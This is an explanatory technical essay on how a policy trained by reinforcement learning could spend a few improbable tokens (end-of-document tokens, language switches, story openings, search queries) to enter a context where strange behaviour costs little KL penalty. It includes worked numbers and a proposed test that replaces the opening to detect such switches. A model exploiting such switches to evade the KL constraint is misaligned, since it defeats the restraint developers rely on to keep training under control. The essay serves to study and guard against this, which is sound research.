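# Context switches under a KL penalty: how a few unlikely tokens can make later strange behavior cheap

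## What a KL penalty to a reference model measures

A KL penalty is a term in the objective that developers use to train a language model by reinforcement learning. It lowers the model's reward in proportion to how far the model's behavior departs from that of a second, fixed model, which usually learned by imitating people. Developers use it to keep the trained model close to ordinary human-like behavior while it learns to score well. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argued that this protection has a gap. The trained model can produce a few tokens that are unlikely under the fixed model and so reach a context in which the fixed model itself predicts odd behavior, where behaving oddly incurs little further penalty.

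A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A policy is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action or token, given everything so far. Sampling repeatedly from a policy produces a text, or a series of actions if some of the tokens are commands to a computer. The reference model, also called the base policy, is the fixed policy against which the policy under training is compared. The policy under training normally starts as a copy of the reference model. The demonstrator is the source whose behavior the reference model learned to predict, which in the simplest case is humans whom the designers trust.

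It is a useful idealization to say that a reference model predicts what humans would do. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often a model already trained on example conversations to follow instructions, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The example conversations need not all come from people either. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, describes using reinforcement learning and rejection sampling to improve the data for the model's supervised stage.

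The reward comes from a separate source, such as a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons to score responses, or a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. In both cases the reward only approximates what the designers want. A reward model makes errors, and code can pass the tests without doing the job. Optimizing a policy too hard for such a reward can produce plainly bad results. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden changes of language, piles of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

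### The divergence of a single choice

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a policy from a reference model is the expected log-ratio of their probabilities, averaged over what the policy does:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(x) · ln [ policy(x) / reference(x) ]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. A policy that gives each answer half the time has a divergence of 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.51 nats. A policy that always answers "no" has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3 nats. If an event has probability p under the reference model, a policy that makes it certain has a divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats. A divergence of 10 nats is therefore enough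 to guarantee something that the reference model would do once in about 22,000 attempts.

Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence in terms of an observer who does not know whether the policy or the reference model is producing the behavior. When it is the policy, the divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer should expect to collect.

The order of the two arguments can greatly change the KL divergence. For the policy that always answers "no", KL(reference ‖ policy) is infinite, because the reference model sometimes answers "yes" and the policy never does. A KL penalty uses KL(policy ‖ reference), often called the reverse KL. Imitation training uses the opposite order. The standard loss for next-token prediction is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens in the data. Lambert derives that this loss equals KL(demonstrator ‖ model), which is averaged over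 what the demonstrator does, plus a constant that training cannot change.

A reference model's imitation loss rises sharply if it gives low probability to something people often do, but only slightly if it gives some probability to things people never do. For example, giving a probability of one in a thousand to an action the demonstrator never takes adds only about 0.001 nats to the loss. A policy that copies this reference model exactly has a KL penalty of zero, but KL(policy ‖ demonstrator) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes that action. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that two policies can each be arbitrarily close to the same reference while one is infinitely far from the other. A small KL penalty to a good imitator therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays near the demonstrator.

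### From one token to a whole text

A response may contain thousands of tokens, and the divergence between two distributions over whole responses sounds like a hopeless thing to compute. What makes it manageable is a chain rule. Write hₜ for everything that precedes token yₜ. The probability of a text y under either model is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its own history, and the logarithm turns the ratio of two products into a sum:

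ln [ policy(y) / reference(y) ] = Σₜ ln [ policy(yₜ | hₜ) / reference(yₜ | hₜ) ]

Averaging both sides over texts that the policy generates gives

KL(whole text) = Σₜ E [ KL( policy(· | hₜ) ‖ reference(· | hₜ) ) ], with hₜ drawn from the policy.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, state the same identity, which is exact. In practice, a training program samples a response from the policy, runs the reference model over the same tokens, and adds up the differences in log-probability.

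The policy generates all the histories in this formula. At token 50, the calculation gives the reference model the policy's first 49 tokens as context and compares the two models' distributions over the next token. If some of those 49 tokens were unlikely under the reference model, they raised the penalty once, at the steps where they occurred, and their improbability doesn't affect the new term. Because the reference model's predictions change with the context, a sentence that would incur a very large penalty after an ordinary opening can incur a small one after a strange opening.

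When an agent also receives observations from a user or a computer, only its actions contribute to the divergence, because the environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy took it. Cohen and colleagues use a stricter version in their theory. They take the largest divergence over all possible sequences of observations, so that a limit holds no matter what the agent observes.

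The chain rule also shows how some training code departs from the penalty as defined. Changing the probability of an early token changes which histories occur later, and so changes the later terms of the sum. Entesari and colleagues therefore split the gradient of the divergence into a direct effect on the current token's distribution and an indirect effect on everything after it. Tang and Munos found that several open-source projects differentiate each token's term separately, which omits the indirect effect. In such code, the KL term penalizes a token for being unlikely under the reference model but doesn't reward it for reducing the penalty on later tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), which compares these implementations, shows that subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average when the training samples come from the current policy. The measured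 divergence is the same either way, but the gradient used to reduce it differs.

### A price per nat, a cap, and an average

There are two ways to turn the divergence into a restraint. The usual one is a KL coefficient, written β, which sets a price per nat:

maximize E[reward] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, a divergence of 10 nats over the response subtracts 0.5, half the reward range. That penalty may outweigh a small improvement in reward but not a large one. A coefficient therefore sets no fixed limit on divergence, whereas a KL budget caps the total over an episode, say at 10 nats, and lets the policy diverge below the cap without losing any reward.

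When Cohen and colleagues used a fixed coefficient in their experiments, the penalty no longer made much difference once the agent discovered a strategy with high enough reward. When they raised the coefficient far enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They switched to a budget, which they built into the architecture of the policy. Earlier work on language models had used a coefficient that behaved roughly like a budget over the course of training. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, describes how the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models chose a target divergence. After each update, a controller raised β if the divergence was above the target and lowered it if below, by at most 2 percent at a time. Later practice mostly returned to a small constant.

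It also matters whether one reports the total divergence or the average per token. A small average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a reply of 200 tokens and 1,000 nats over a reasoning trace of 20,000. Conversely, if a policy diverges by 10 nats over its first few tokens and almost nothing afterwards, its average falls as the text gets longer, even though the early departure is just as large and more text follows it. Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think in terms of the total, which is surely right for the question here. Some common training objectives average their terms over the tokens of a response. If the KL term is among them, the penalty for one early departure shrinks as responses grow.

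### Why developers use the penalty

The main reason for the penalty is that the learned reward is flawed. A policy that maximizes this reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Those errors tend to be worst on text unlike the reward model's training data, and the penalty discourages such text. *A Comedy of Estimators* adds that the penalty is also meant to keep the language from drifting and the model from forgetting what it could do before. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in the UK AI Security Institute study *Preliminary investigation*, also list legibility as a benefit, meaning that people can still read what the model writes.

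Reports from practice support some of this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes a failure in which the reward climbs steadily and the run looks successful, while divergence from the reference grows without limit and scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports training a model on mathematics with coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 against a frozen copy of the starting model. Among the nonzero settings, a larger coefficient meant less deterioration in how well the model predicted held-out text, but the penalty came with a large reduction in mathematical performance. That reduction partly explains why developers are tempted to drop the penalty.

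KL divergence also guarantees that a policy with finite divergence never does anything the reference model gives probability zero, which appeals to anyone worried about disasters. If the policy gives such an outcome any positive probability, the log-ratio is infinite and so is the divergence. Other measures of difference, such as total variation distance, lack this property. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event, so moving 1 percent of the probability onto an impossible outcome changes it by just 0.01.

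For language models, however, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because their final layer normally gives every token some positive probability, so almost nothing is strictly impossible. Raising an event's probability from q to p takes a KL divergence of at least p · ln(p/q) + (1−p) · ln((1−p)/(1−q)) nats. With a budget of 1 nat, a policy can make a one-in-a-million event happen nearly 10 percent of the time, and with 10 nats, about 76 percent of the time. Cohen and colleagues write that the method ensures that very bad outcomes which are unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely, but this holds only if the budget is small enough or the outcome is unlikely enough.

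### Who still uses it

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were reinforcement learners with a KL penalty to a purely predictive base policy. This is no longer true. The penalty is still common in training on human preferences, where Lambert describes it as part of most implementations as of 2026. It has become much less common in training on verifiable rewards, which are harder to exploit than a reward model, and in training agents that use tools.

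*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential Chinese reasoning model, keeps a KL term but periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy. The penalty then limits how far the model moves between replacements, but not how far it ends up from the original imitator. *What Broke & Why* warns against replacing the reference for this reason. The *GLM-5* report removes the term from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". In *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (2026), Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues set the coefficient to zero for a coding model from the software company JetBrains, and observe that recent large open systems have converged on leaving the term out. Lambert reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, so the final version has none. By contrast, the open-source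 training library open-instruct uses a constant β of 0.05.

Sources conflict on whether Kimi uses a KL penalty. Golechha and colleagues list the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Kimi among those whose pipelines include a reverse-KL penalty or an equivalent per-token term, while Lambert states that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's statement is more specific. Little is known publicly about proprietary models, and Golechha and colleagues note that this includes whether the frontier laboratories use KL penalties at all.

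Training can still use a KL divergence when the penalty's coefficient is zero. The last stage of GLM-5 trains the policy on its own samples to match earlier checkpoints of the model. The signal at each token is the log-ratio of the checkpoint's probability to the policy's, which on average is the negative of the KL divergence. Here the divergence is the whole objective, although the checkpoints have already been through reinforcement learning and no longer simply imitate people. Lambert also cites evidence from Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning on a policy's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. But this tendency does not reduce the reward for any particular departure. Where developers have removed the penalty, a policy loses no reward for departing from the reference, whether or not its strange behavior follows an unusual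 opening.

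## What a context switch is and what it costs

A context switch is a short run of actions, unlikely under the reference model, after which the reference model's predictions for later actions change greatly. Cohen and colleagues describe such a policy as having an upfront cost for switching to simple behavior and minimal cost from then on. Since the divergence over an episode is a sum over its steps, the price can be written as

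total price = entry cost + residual cost × remaining length

The entry cost is the divergence over the steps that make the switch. The residual cost is the average divergence per step afterwards.

Any episode can be split this way at any point, so the formula alone doesn't identify a context switch. To identify one, we have to compare the later behavior with the same behavior after an ordinary opening. Suppose the behavior adds 4 nats of KL per step after an ordinary opening, but only 0.01 nats per step after an unusual opening that itself adds 10 nats. Within three steps, the unusual opening saves more than the 10 nats it added, and each further step saves almost 4 more.

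Often many openings lead to the same context, which reduces the KL divergence needed to reach it. Suppose a thousand openings would work, each with a probability of one in ten million under the reference model. Always using one particular opening adds 16.1 nats of KL divergence, but choosing among all thousand in proportion to their reference probabilities adds only 9.2 nats, because their combined probability is one in 10,000.

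### The mixture bound

For one class of reference models, it is possible to prove that the price stops growing with length. A Bayesian mixture is a predictor that averages many hypotheses, weighting each by how well it has predicted so far. Each hypothesis is itself a complete rule for predicting what comes next. Suppose the reference model is such a mixture, and that a hypothesis ν has weight w at the moment the policy starts to act. The mixture's probability for a continuation y is a weighted sum:

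reference(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · νᵢ(y)

No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as the single term for ν:

reference(y) ≥ w · ν(y)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln [ ν(y) / reference(y) ] ≤ ln(1/w)

This bound holds for every continuation, so it also holds for the average over continuations drawn from ν, which is KL(ν ‖ reference). A policy that imitates ν exactly therefore has a KL divergence from the reference of at most ln(1/w) nats. The bound doesn't depend on the length of y, so it is the same for ten steps as for ten million. For a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million, the total divergence is at most about 13.8 nats, however long the policy imitates it.

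Genewein, Delétang and colleagues prove the inequality in three lines in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), and *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) states it for any countable set of hypotheses. The inequality is useful for prediction because, if any hypothesis in the mixture predicts well, the mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most a constant. The same constant limits the KL penalty for imitating any hypothesis in the mixture, including one that describes terrible behavior.

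A policy needn't match the hypothesis exactly. The same inequality gives a more general bound:

KL(policy ‖ reference) ≤ ln(1/w) + KL(policy ‖ ν)

The last term can grow with length, and it produces the residual cost.

The KL penalty comes early because of how the weights are updated. Genewein and colleagues show that the new weight of a hypothesis ν is its old weight multiplied by ν(y)/reference(y). The log-ratio that the policy accumulates by imitating ν is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which the weight of ν has grown. Since a weight can't exceed 1, the log-ratio can barely grow further once the weight is close to 1. This matters only if real language models behave enough like mixtures, a question covered in the next section.

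### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. At each step an agent does either a or b. The reference model is a mixture of a normal mode, which does b with probability 0.01 per step, and an odd mode, which does b with probability 0.99. The odd mode starts with a weight of 0.0001. The policy always does b.

| Step | Weight of odd mode before the step | Reference probability of b | Cost of the step (nats) | Total so far (nats) | Average per step (nats) |
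|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 0.0098 | 0.0196 | 3.93 | 8.53 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.70 | 9.23 | 3.08 |
| 4 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.02 | 9.25 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 9.26 | 1.85 |
| 50 | nearly 1 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 9.71 | 0.19 |
| 500 | nearly 1 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 14.24 | 0.028 |
| 5,000 | nearly 1 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 59.46 | 0.012 |

Each b is 99 times as likely in the odd mode as in the normal mode, so it multiplies the odds of the odd mode by 99. Those odds start at about 1 to 10,000. After one b they are about 1 to 100, after two they are roughly even, and after three they are about 100 to 1. From the fourth step on, the reference model gives b a high probability. The KL penalty for 500 steps of b is about 14.2 nats, of which 9.2 is the ln(1/w) term in the mixture bound. The other 5 nats come from the policy choosing b every time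 when the odd mode chooses it only 99 times in 100. If the reference model had only the normal mode, the penalty would be about 2,303 nats.

The average per step falls toward 0.01 as the episode gets longer, even though the behavior stays the same. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, uses this average in its standard objective, as *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) shows. With a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty for the 500 steps above would lower the objective by about 0.71 if it used the total and by 0.0014 if it used the average.

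*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) defends averaging the penalty over tokens, arguing that a summed penalty grows in proportion to length and so can favor short outputs. This is a fair objection to summing when the divergence per token is roughly constant. After a context switch, however, the sum barely grows, and averaging mostly hides the penalty from the unlikely tokens that caused the switch.

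The example also shows that if training code leaves a token's effect on later terms out of the gradient, the gradient can favor the first token that leads to the higher total. Suppose the policy will do b from the second step on, whatever it does first. If it starts with b, the total is 14.2 nats. If it starts with a, the total is 18.8 nats, because a makes the odd mode about a hundred times less likely just before the policy starts doing b. The sequence-level gradient in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) includes the later terms, so it favors b at the first step by 4.6 nats. The token-level gradient omits them, leaving 4.60 nats for b and 0.01 for a, so it favors a by about the same amount.

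Each ordinary a adds 4.6 nats to the KL penalty for a later switch to the odd mode. After four of them, the odd mode's weight is about one in a trillion and the penalty is 27.6 nats. On these assumptions, a long ordinary history would be excellent protection against a switch.

But the assumptions leave out hypotheses in which the source changes partway through. Genewein and colleagues study such sources because natural documents often change topic without explicit warning. In one of their priors, the probability of a change at a given step is 1/(2n), where n is the length of the current segment. After 1,000 ordinary steps, a change adds ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats, to the entry cost, and singling out the odd mode among everything that might follow adds more. The entry cost still rises with the length of the history, but only logarithmically. The same hypotheses allow the odd mode to end, which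 slightly raises the residual cost. If the reference model gives the mode a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending at each step, staying in it adds at most about 0.001 nats per step.

### What has to be true for a switch to pay

The KL divergence added by the entry must fit below the cap if there is a KL budget, and the extra reward must exceed the entry's penalty if there is a KL coefficient. An entry that would exceed the cap if it happened in every episode may still be possible in some of them. For example, a cap of 5 nats is enough to force an opening that originally had probability 0.0001 in about 62 percent of episodes.

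The context also has to persist. Suppose entering an odd context adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence and the context lasts 50 steps. A policy that stays in it for 500 steps has to enter it ten times, which adds 92 nats. If the context lasted all 500 steps, the policy would enter it once and add only 9.2 nats.

In the new context, the reference model has to give the desired behavior a fairly high probability. A large change in its predictions isn't enough. For example, if a policy starts writing in French, the reference model will predict French words, but it may be no more likely than before to predict flattery or a destructive command.

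Finally, the behavior has to earn reward, and most strange contexts don't help with that. For example, text that has collapsed into repetition is very predictable, so continuing it adds very little KL penalty, but a program that checks mathematical answers will give it no reward.

### Some cases

One way to switch context is to produce an end-of-document token. According to *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022), developers of large language models usually shuffle their training documents and join them with a special separator token, so the text after a separator is normally unrelated to the text before it. The token is unlikely in the middle of a conversation, so producing it adds to the KL penalty, but afterwards the reference model should predict the beginning of some new document. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025)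 found that text models generate from an empty prompt is closer to the training corpus than text they generate as a continuation.

The token works as a reset, weakening predictions that depended on the conversation without favoring any particular behavior. If the policy needs a type of document that makes up one in 10,000 of the training corpus, getting there adds another 9.2 nats. The reset may also be incomplete. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) joined unrelated documents with such a token and found that the earlier document could still interfere with the predictions of models trained in the ordinary way. The policy can exploit the token only if the software continues generating after it. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the episode did continue.

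English-centric models sometimes answer in English when the user wrote in another language. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) tested how far this depends on the first wrong-language token. In Llama3-8B responses that changed language, they replaced that token with the one from a multilingually trained version of the model. Averaged over 15 languages, the share of responses entirely in the right language rose from 36.5 to 68.9 percent. Changing one token can therefore change the language of much of what follows, though nearly a third of responses still contained a line in the wrong language.

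Switching languages can add very little KL penalty. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B at points where a token from another language was among the candidates for sampling, and found that this token had the highest probability 56.74 percent of the time. Raising a token's probability from one half to one adds only about 0.7 nats of KL divergence. But the model was already prone to change language at these points, and the researchers chose data to provoke it, so switching in an ordinary English conversation would add a much larger penalty. A change of language clearly meets the condition of persistence, and it sometimes meets the condition of a low KL penalty. Separate evidence is needed to show that the reference model behaves differently in the new language in a way that earns reward.

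Characters in fiction lie, threaten and plot, so a model trained on human writing should assign such text a much higher probability in a story than in a helpful reply. A few words that open a story can therefore lower the KL penalty on it, but only for text that fits the story. If the reward depends on commands to a computer, a villain's speech doesn't help unless the story also makes those commands likely.

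Real training may have produced a benign context switch in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the finding that random rewards raised the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of code. If so, the switch incurred only a small KL penalty, because this mode was already quite likely under the reference model, and much better answers followed. But there are other explanations, including that the model had seen the test problems before, and the review leaves the question open. The gains also largely disappeared on a newer test, and models from other families improved little or got worse.

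An agent with a search engine can get a strange page back from an ordinary query. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to search while reasoning. Its software inserts the retrieved text into the context, where it influences every later token, but leaves it out of both the reward gradient and the KL term. *What Broke & Why* recommends excluding such tokens from the loss in all training of this kind, because the model didn't write them.

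The exclusion is correct, since only the agent's own actions contribute to the divergence. But it means the environment can supply the new context without adding to the divergence, so only the query counts. If the reference model would make that query one time in 20, making it every time adds 3 nats. The switch works only if a suitable page exists and the agent learns the query that retrieves it. This seems to me the most worrying of the four cases, because a KL budget too small for any of the others could still allow it.

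### Steady drift and rare extremes

A policy can reach a similar total divergence without a context switch. Suppose it uses slightly simpler words throughout, which adds 0.03 nats per step. Over 500 steps this comes to 15 nats, close to the 14.2 in the worked example. Over 5,000 steps it comes to 150 nats, compared with 59 for the context switch.

Ordinary training on mathematics seems closer to incurring repeated small KL penalties than one large one. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. One version's predictions were almost identical to the original model's at more than 83 percent of positions, and the other's at more than 98 percent. The differences were larger near the start of responses, as one would expect from a context switch, but large differences also recurred throughout individual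 responses.

The team then had the original model write the responses, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed strongly. After a set number of substitutions, the original model continued alone. For the version with the smaller changes, substituting about 38 tokens per response raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 8 percent to over 25 percent, which matched the trained model. The first few substitutions helped, but accuracy kept rising smoothly with more of them. Under a pure context switch, most of the gain would have come from the opening tokens.

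The study is less informative about how much KL divergence each switch adds. It measures Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If training made a one-in-a-million token certain, the KL divergence would be 13.8 nats but this measure would be at most 0.69, so a very large KL divergence wouldn't stand out. However, at the positions with large differences, more than 80 percent of the trained models' top choices were already among the original model's top three, so very large KL divergences were probably uncommon.

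A policy may also depart from the reference only at the end, by giving an unusual final answer after ordinary reasoning. The departure is penalized only on the answer's tokens, but it doesn't reduce the penalty on any later behavior. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) excludes the final answer from both the reward gradient and the KL term, so a departure there incurs no KL penalty. Excluding an early part of the response would be riskier, because the policy could then use unpenalized tokens to set the context for the rest.

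*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a different weakness of the KL penalty. The policy it considers behaves like the reference model in almost every episode and produces an outcome with enormous reward in the rest. Raising that outcome's probability from q to a small but much larger α adds only about α · ln(α/q) nats to the KL divergence. The paper proves that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger rewards falls more slowly than any exponential, some policy reaches any desired average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. For example, suppose rewards above t have probability 1/t² for large t. Raising the probability of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average reward and less than 0.0002 nats to the divergence.

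This method needs rewards with no upper limit, or a very high one, whereas a context switch works with rewards between 0 and 1, because the behavior happens in most episodes and the policy gets a modest reward each time. Kwa and colleagues also found that the reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for a token sequence with an extremely high score, the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. Using it in 1 percent of episodes would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and add about 0.026 to the average reward. With about the same KL divergence, the policy in the worked example does b for 500 steps in every episode.

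### Replacing the opening

We can use this definition to test whether an episode generated by the policy contains a context switch. We keep the later actions fixed, replace the opening with ordinary tokens sampled from the reference model at the same place, and recalculate the probability that the reference model assigns to the later actions. After a context switch, that probability should be much lower with the ordinary opening than with the real one. Under steady drift, the replacement should make little difference.

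In the worked example, replacing the first four b's with a's raises the KL penalty on the next b from 0.01 to 4.6 nats. The total penalty over the remaining 496 steps rises from 5.0 to 32.6 nats, still far below the 2,284 nats it would be against the normal mode alone. The total stays that low because the later b's are themselves evidence for the odd mode, and within about seven steps they restore the context that the replacement removed. It is therefore better to look at the penalty step by step than at the total. Replacing everything before a given step also shows what the penalty on that step would be in a wholly ordinary context.

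Published experiments come close to this test. Nie and colleagues replaced a single token. In one experiment, *Sparse but Critical* replaced some of the trained model's tokens with the original model's, and about 29 replacements per response brought accuracy on the competition problems back down to the original level. Both studies measured how behavior changed after the replacement, whereas the test proposed here holds the later behavior fixed and measures the KL penalty it incurs. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* scores a fixed text under contexts of different lengths. Using a context short enough to exclude the opening gives a quick approximation of the proposed test, although it also removes any instructions that came before the opening.

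Replacing the opening can also make later text less likely simply because that text refers back to the opening. For example, if a story loses its first paragraph, its characters' names become surprising, even if the story is conventional. Making the same replacement in episodes generated by the reference model gives a baseline for this effect. A loss of probability is evidence of a context switch only if it is well beyond that baseline.

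## Why the reference model predicts more of the same after a strange start

A reference model has no record of who wrote the text in its context. During imitation training, the next token always came from the same document as the text before it, so the earlier text was evidence about what followed. A document that opened with misspelled threats was more likely than others to contain misspelled threats later, and a model that predicted this had a lower loss. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes the opening, so a strange opening no longer comes from a strange author. The reference model still computes its predictions the same way, so a strange opening raises the probability it assigns to more strange text.

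In the worked example, the KL penalty for each b fell because of this calculation, which was done as if one of the two modes had produced each b, although the policy actually did.

A single earlier word can affect a model's later answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that placed the answer "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn and then posed a different question. The earlier answer shifted the odds of the later one, although the conversation included no instruction to be consistent.

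### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) studies what happens when a model that has learned to predict an expert starts to act in the expert's place. Its smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the box with the prize. The model learns from records of many games, which show the box the expert opened and its contents but not what the expert knew.

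The model predicts well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

Now suppose the model plays the game itself, samples a box from its own prediction, and gets box 1. If it treats this choice like an entry in the records, Bayes' rule gives

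P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The model again predicts a prize with certainty, but the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The mistake is in using the factors 1 and 0, the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 under each arrangement. The expert did not make this choice, so the choice carries no information about where the prize is.

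The correction is to treat the action as an intervention, meaning something set from outside, which the theory of causation writes as do(...). An intervention drops those two factors:

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½

The model now predicts a prize with probability one half, and it still updates on what is in the box. In general, intervening updates only on observations, while conditioning also updates on actions.

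A model can remain self-deluded for many rounds despite evidence against its belief. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, an expert plays five slot machines, choosing the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. If a model conditions on its own choices, each time it picks a machine, the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, go up by a factor of 6. If the machine then fails to pay, the odds go down by a factor of 3, so a losing pick still doubles them. In one run, the model picked the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, won five times, and never tried the best machine. In all three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it settled on the best machine.

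*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a language model can't tell who wrote a research paper and wrongly guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model then predicts text consistent with Maxwell being the author.

They also measured the effect in a game in which a small transformer flips 15 switches to open a padlock. The expert players in its training data knew the code, five digits of which changed from game to game. The model had no access to those five, but it predicted success after its own guesses as if an expert had made them. A KL-based measure of this error fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after further training on games the model had played itself.

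### What carries over to a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, the reference model conditions on the policy's tokens in the same way, but it only scores them. Ortega and colleagues were writing about a model that samples its own actions, and they were concerned that it would perform poorly.

The chain rule gives the correct total divergence only if the reference model conditions on every earlier token. The model may predict very well how a document with this opening usually continues, but the designers need a prediction of what a trusted person would do on finding that a machine had just written the opening. The model's prediction is a "delusion" only if it is treated as a prediction of that person's behavior.

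The potential harm is also greater with a policy trained on reward, because it can learn whichever opening leads to the highest-reward continuation. A model that samples its own actions falls into self-delusions at random, and mostly into likely ones.

Treating the policy's actions as interventions would remove most of the reduction in the KL penalty. In the worked example, no b would count as evidence for the odd mode, so its weight would stay at 0.0001. Each b would then add 4.6 nats, and 500 of them would add about 2,298 nats instead of 14.2.

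Such a reference model is hard to build, however. A language model supplies only conditional probabilities, and an intervention also requires a causal model of the hidden facts that influenced the author. Ortega and colleagues consider it an open problem to learn such a causal model from recorded demonstrations alone. If an expert is available during training, they propose letting the model act, asking what the expert would have done at that point, and training on the answer. Protecting a KL penalty this way would require people to supply answers after openings that people don't write.

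Training on the model's own outputs, as Douglas and colleagues did, is easier, and many reference models have already had some of this training. But most of these outputs begin in ways that are likely under the model, unlike a context switch.

Self-delusion also matters less when the observations are informative. If a prompt describes the task and the author's intentions in detail, the policy's own words have less effect on the reference model's predictions. A detailed prompt probably helps least in a long reasoning trace, where the policy may write thousands of tokens without any new observation.

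### Repeated sentences

People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. The rate in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is about 0.02 percent. So repetition is a convenient test of whether strange text makes more of the same likely.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103 and gave it contexts that repeated one sentence up to 100 times. For each repeat, they measured the average probability of the sentence's tokens, the share of tokens that were more probable than at their first occurrence, and the share that were both more probable and the model's top prediction. After the sentence had appeared once, more than 90 percent of its tokens were more probable. All three measures then rose almost steadily with further repeats before leveling off.

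The effect was weaker for sentences of randomly chosen tokens than for sentences from books or Wikipedia. However, in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on models with up to 65 billion parameters and found that even random-token sentences reached a probability near one. They suggest that the earlier result came from a smaller model trained on much less text. If the effect were weaker for random tokens in all models, this would limit context switches, because the least likely openings would also have the least influence on what follows.

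In one example, LLaMA-7B gave "A" a probability of 0.03 after the words "Answer is". After enough repeats of "Answer is A", the probability was almost 1. For a policy that always writes "A" there, the KL penalty on that token falls from 3.5 nats to almost zero.

Starting with gibberish still adds a lot to the KL divergence. A particular string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would add 104 nats even if the reference model gave every token the same probability, and in an ordinary context it gives most random tokens a much lower probability than that. An opening that keeps the divergence small therefore has to be unusual but much more likely than random tokens.

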